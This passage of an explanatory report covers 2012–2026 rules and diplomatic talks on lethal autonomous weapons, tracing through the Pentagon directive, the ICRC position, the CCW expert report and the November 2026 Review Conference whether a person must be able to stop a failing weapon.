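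The testing rules address several of the problems that make failures hard to foresee. Weapons must work as anticipated in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts, and engineers must test them again after software changes. The testing must also be as rigorous as the possible consequences of an unintended engagement warrant. This is sensible, because a fleet that could make 1,000 wrong attacks needs much stronger evidence than a missile that can make one. But the directive gives no figures, so officials decide how many trials are enough.

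Weapons must also complete their attacks within the time and area that the commander intended. A weapon that cannot do so must either end the engagement or request operator input before continuing. Because ending the engagement is enough, a timer can satisfy this rule without anyone being in contact with the weapon.

Under the 2012 text, semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms must not select targets that no authorised person has chosen if they lose communications. This matches Scharre's fail-safe rule, under which a jammed drone attacks only what its controller has already approved. However, the 2012 rule does not cover autonomous weapons, so a military that wants a drone to keep choosing new targets after jamming can seek approval for it as an autonomous weapon.

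Two other provisions come closer to requiring a stop button. The operator's interface must provide clear procedures for switching the weapon's functions on and off. The 2023 version also applies the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, including one that calls for the ability to "disengage or deactivate" systems that show unintended behaviour. The Defense Innovation Board's 2019 draft of that principle called for "human or automated disengagement or deactivation". The Pentagon dropped "human or automated" when it adopted the principles in 2020, but it did not specify that a person must do the deactivating.

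An American version of the Zaporizhzhia drone would therefore raise awkward questions at the senior review, but the officials could still approve it. The Pentagon can also change the directive, because it is internal policy. Congress has required the Pentagon to report any changes within 30 days, but the changes do not need congressional approval.

The United States has promoted a similar standard abroad. Its *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, which more than 50 states had endorsed by the end of 2024, calls for safeguards against failure, such as the ability to deactivate systems that behave in unintended ways. The declaration is not legally binding, and automatic deactivation would seem to satisfy it.

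### The Red Cross position

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes and helps to develop the laws of war, wants new binding rules. Its 2021 position has three parts:

- A ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons.
- A ban on autonomous weapons that target people.
- Limits on all others, covering their targets, area, duration, scale and the situations in which militaries use them, along with human supervision and the ability to intervene and deactivate them in time.

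The ICRC calls a weapon unpredictable if its design or how it is used prevents people from sufficiently understanding, predicting and explaining its effects. Predictability therefore depends on the situation as well as the weapon. A radar-hunting drone might be predictable over an empty sea but unpredictable over a city where the air traffic radars resemble military ones. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) supported a draft ban on using weapons whose effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the laws of war require.

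Such a ban would cover weapons whose users know, or should know, that they cannot predict the effects. It would be much less useful against a weapon that everyone wrongly believes to be predictable. The F-22 would probably have passed a predictability test the day before its computers failed at the date line. At the Geneva talks, Singapore pointed out that the law depends on what people expect beforehand, not on perfect prediction, and that under the ICRC's own commentaries a weapon is judged by its normal or expected use. This standard is reasonable, since no weapon could pass a test of perfect prediction, but it means that a ban on unpredictable weapons cannot replace a fail-safe.

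The ban on autonomous weapons that target people has a different purpose. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which these weapons would not pose a significant risk to civilians and to wounded or surrendering soldiers. It also fears that police forces, armed groups and criminals would acquire them.

The ICRC would also limit the targets of autonomous weapons to objects that are military "by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars. Its example is a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then returns to ordinary service. A weapon that had learned to attack the bus might hit it after the soldiers had gone. The restriction would leave fewer mistakes for a human supervisor to catch, but it would not stop a seeker from mistaking a friendly radar for an enemy one.

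Of the proposals discussed here, the ICRC's 2021 position does most to secure a fail-safe, because it includes timely intervention as well as limits. The ICRC's more recent statements are more permissive about weapons that nobody controls continuously. According to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of the talks, the ICRC told delegates that the laws of war require people to control a weapon's effects in a specific attack, but not necessarily to control the weapon directly. A small warhead and a ten-minute time limit can give people some control over a weapon's effects even if nobody can communicate with it.

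### The dispute over meaningful human control

Article 36, a British campaign group, popularised the term "meaningful human control" in 2013. Many states could support the term because it did not define control, but that also made it hard to turn into a rule. In *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (2015), Michael Horowitz and Scharre proposed three conditions. People should make informed and conscious decisions about using weapons, they should have enough information to judge whether an attack is lawful, and they should be properly trained to use a weapon that has been designed and tested for effective control. A Harpy crew might meet all three conditions at launch and still be unable to call the weapon back.

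In 2018, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven gave a more philosophical account of meaningful human control. They argued that a system is under such control if it responds to the relevant human reasons and its behaviour can be traced to someone who understands both the system and their own responsibility for it. On this account, a person could control a weapon without being in contact with it. But the weapon may stop responding to those reasons in a situation its designers never considered, and a person who can intervene then becomes valuable.

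The draft that states discussed in Geneva in early 2026 used the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". By September they were debating the chair's proposal to replace it with "control and human judgment". Israel welcomed the change because the old phrase could suggest that people had to control the weapon throughout its operation. In Israel's view, people can also exercise judgement through the weapon's design, the limits they set for it, and the decision to activate it. Britain argued that human control is only one of several kinds of control a military may need. On that view, a no-fire zone enforced by software could also count as control.

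Human Rights Watch's statement to the meeting, *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), instead asked states to attach the word "human" to both "judgment" and "control". Greece preferred the original order but accepted the new one because the text made clear that humans exercise the control.

A more important disagreement was over a proposal that people should remain able to give effect to their judgement "throughout the operation of the system". This would have come close to requiring a working fail-safe. Singapore objected that the proposal implied constant human control, which it said contradicts the idea of autonomy. It gave the example of an air defence system that has only seconds to respond, too little time for anyone to intervene meaningfully.

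Singapore is right that a person may be unable to check each shot, but people can keep the power to intervene without using it constantly. American commanders used that power in 2003, when they took their Patriots out of automatic operation after the loss of the Tornado. The proposal could have kept a similar power without requiring approval for every engagement.

### The expert group's report of September 2026

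The 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) decide by consensus. Their Group of Governmental Experts spent three years writing elements of a possible "instrument", which could be a binding treaty or looser guidelines. The group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026, although the meeting ended early the next morning (Human Rights Watch, *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing*, 2026).

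The group agreed on a working description of a lethal autonomous weapon. In a statement the United Nations recorded shortly before the report was adopted, the chair explained that the description depends on what a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended. A weapon counts as autonomous if it selects its own targets from a broad category, but not if it is aimed at a particular formation that the attackers have identified. The Harpy would therefore appear to count and the HARM would not, much as in Scharre's classification.

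The final text is weaker on predictability than the July draft, which required weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. The chair kept this paragraph in his draft of 3 September and added clarifications, according to a United Nations transcript. He acknowledged that some delegations did not regard the four terms as agreed legal terms, though many others considered them very important. Human Rights Watch, which blames states including Russia and the United States for weakening the text, reports that the final version removed all four. The report still requires that people can understand the use and anticipated effects of these weapons in different circumstances, according to the chair's summary in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

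The final version also dropped references to design and development. This could matter more for a fail-safe than losing the word "predictable". If engineers build a drone without a receiver, a commander cannot add a stop command on the day of the attack. A rule on use could still forbid the commander to launch it, but by then the army may have bought thousands of these drones.

On human judgement, the report requires "control and human judgment" to ensure that the weapons comply with the law, and it describes measures for exercising them. The July draft listed four kinds of measure:

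- oversight by a responsible chain of command
- limits on targets, time, area, scale and number of engagements
- a guarantee that only a human can change the target and mission parameters
- the ability to deactivate or neutralise the weapon

Delegates disagreed about how binding these measures should be. The ICRC called them a minimum and wanted all of them to apply to every autonomous weapon, though the details could vary. It also wanted to restore the limit on the number of engagements, which the chair had removed during the session. Such a limit caps the harm a weapon can do, as a small magazine does. Bangladesh complained that phrases such as "can limit" risked making essential safeguards optional. Canada did not regard the measures as existing or cumulative obligations. On Canada's reading, a state could limit a weapon's area and duration without giving anyone the power to stop it.

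Neither the chair's summary of the adopted report nor Human Rights Watch's list of deletions mentions deactivation. Even if the July wording survived, it would not clearly secure a human fail-safe. It called for the ability to deactivate a weapon, which an automatic mechanism might provide. Türkiye stated for the record that the report does not require constant direct human control, and that weapons may act within limits a person has already authorised, including to protect themselves. A drone that fired at a radar after losing its link might fit that interpretation, even though the radar could be friendly.

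The report itself creates no legal obligations. It contains elements for states to consider, and the group agreed on them without deciding whether they would become law.

### Why states disagree about a treaty

Russia told a preparatory meeting that existing law fully applies to these weapons and that it saw no convincing argument for further restrictions. It considers human control important but wants each state to choose the form. It also expects the weapons to reduce harm in war. The United States also argues that existing law is sufficient. In *Humanitarian Benefits of Emerging Technologies in the Area of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2018), it gave examples of benefits such as munitions that disable themselves and more accurate weapons. Texas Public Radio's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that both countries want a freer hand to develop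 the weapons, and critics suspect that this is their motive.

Their legal argument has some force, because existing law already forbids indiscriminate attacks, whatever the weapon. But one government can take "control" to mean a live link, while another takes it to mean a choice made a week earlier. Austria warned that many different national interpretations could undermine the law. Panama argued that human control is also needed to establish who is responsible when an attack breaks the law. Bangladesh wanted clear obligations, because suggestions would let a state avoid measures it found inconvenient.

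Campaigners want a treaty partly because armies are already starting to use these weapons. In a joint statement with Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots, Human Rights Watch (2026) called on states to negotiate within a year, before the weapons became entrenched in military practice. An army that has trained its troops and built its factories around drones without a link to an operator will have to spend much more to comply with a rule on deactivation.

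Most states have said they want negotiations. In October 2026 the First Committee of the UN General Assembly, which handles disarmament, approved a resolution calling for an instrument, with the support of 163 states, according to an ICRC statement quoted by Anews. Such a resolution does not bind states, and a state can support negotiations without supporting any particular rule. The General Assembly's 2025 resolution reaffirmed that nobody may use a weapon that cannot comply with the laws of war, but it also recognised that new technologies might help to protect civilians in some circumstances. States can accept both statements and still disagree about whether to require live supervision.

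### The Review Conference of November 2026

The parties to the convention met in Geneva from 16 November to decide what to do with the experts' report. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting negotiations on rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control or accountability. Stop Killer Robots counted more than 95 countries in favour of a treaty during the conference, according to another Anews report. LB.ua, citing the Guardian, puts the number above 100 and lists Ukraine among the states that supported a protocol or were open to one.

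That was not enough under the consensus rule. Russia's procedural objections led to the cancellation of several formal meetings, and the United States, Russia and Israel opposed a commitment to binding rules, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). The parties reached a compromise early on 21 November. The expert group will spend 2027 and 2028 developing an instrument on how the laws of war apply to autonomous weapons, along with other possible measures. In 2028 it will recommend a legal form for the instrument.

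Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement and said that a binding treaty was still possible. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. The mandate requires the experts to produce an instrument, which goes further than another round of open discussion, but it doesn't require them to include a power to stop the weapons.

The texts differ considerably in how close they come to requiring a person who can stop a failing weapon:

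| Text | Prediction, testing and limits | Must a person be able to stop the weapon? | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additional Protocol I | Attackers must consider expected harm and take precautions | Only a duty to halt an attack once a problem is apparent | Binding on its parties |
| Directive 3000.09 | Realistic tests; limits on time and area | Not always; officials can approve full autonomy | Internal US policy |
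| 2023 Political Declaration | Rigorous testing for well-defined uses | Not necessarily; deactivation may be automatic | Not binding |
| Red Cross position, 2021 | Bans unpredictable weapons; strict limits on others | Yes | A proposal |
| Experts' draft, July 2026 | Predictability, testing and limits | Possibly; it lists the ability to deactivate | A draft |
| Experts' report, September 2026 | People must be able to understand the effects | Not clearly | Not binding |
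| First Committee resolution, October 2026 | Calls for an instrument | No | Not binding |
| Review Conference mandate, November 2026 | For the experts to work out | Undecided | Undecided |

The expert group could settle the matter with a short rule requiring any weapon that chooses its own targets to be able to receive a person's order to stop, and to hold its fire when it can't. A ship's defences could comply because the crew is on board. Long-range drones would have to stop attacking new targets when jammed, so Ukraine and Russia would both give up an advantage they have worked hard to gain. The group would probably need an exception for weapons such as a torpedo that can attack only once in an empty stretch of sea.

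Such a rule would be easier to check than a ban on unpredictable weapons. Investigators in Zaporizhzhia could look for antennas in the wreckage, but they could not have measured from it how well the operators had predicted the drone's behaviour. A missing antenna would be strong evidence that nobody could have stopped the drone by radio. If a drone did have an antenna, inspectors would also need to see tests of the stop command, because the antenna would not prove that anyone was watching or that the software would respond.
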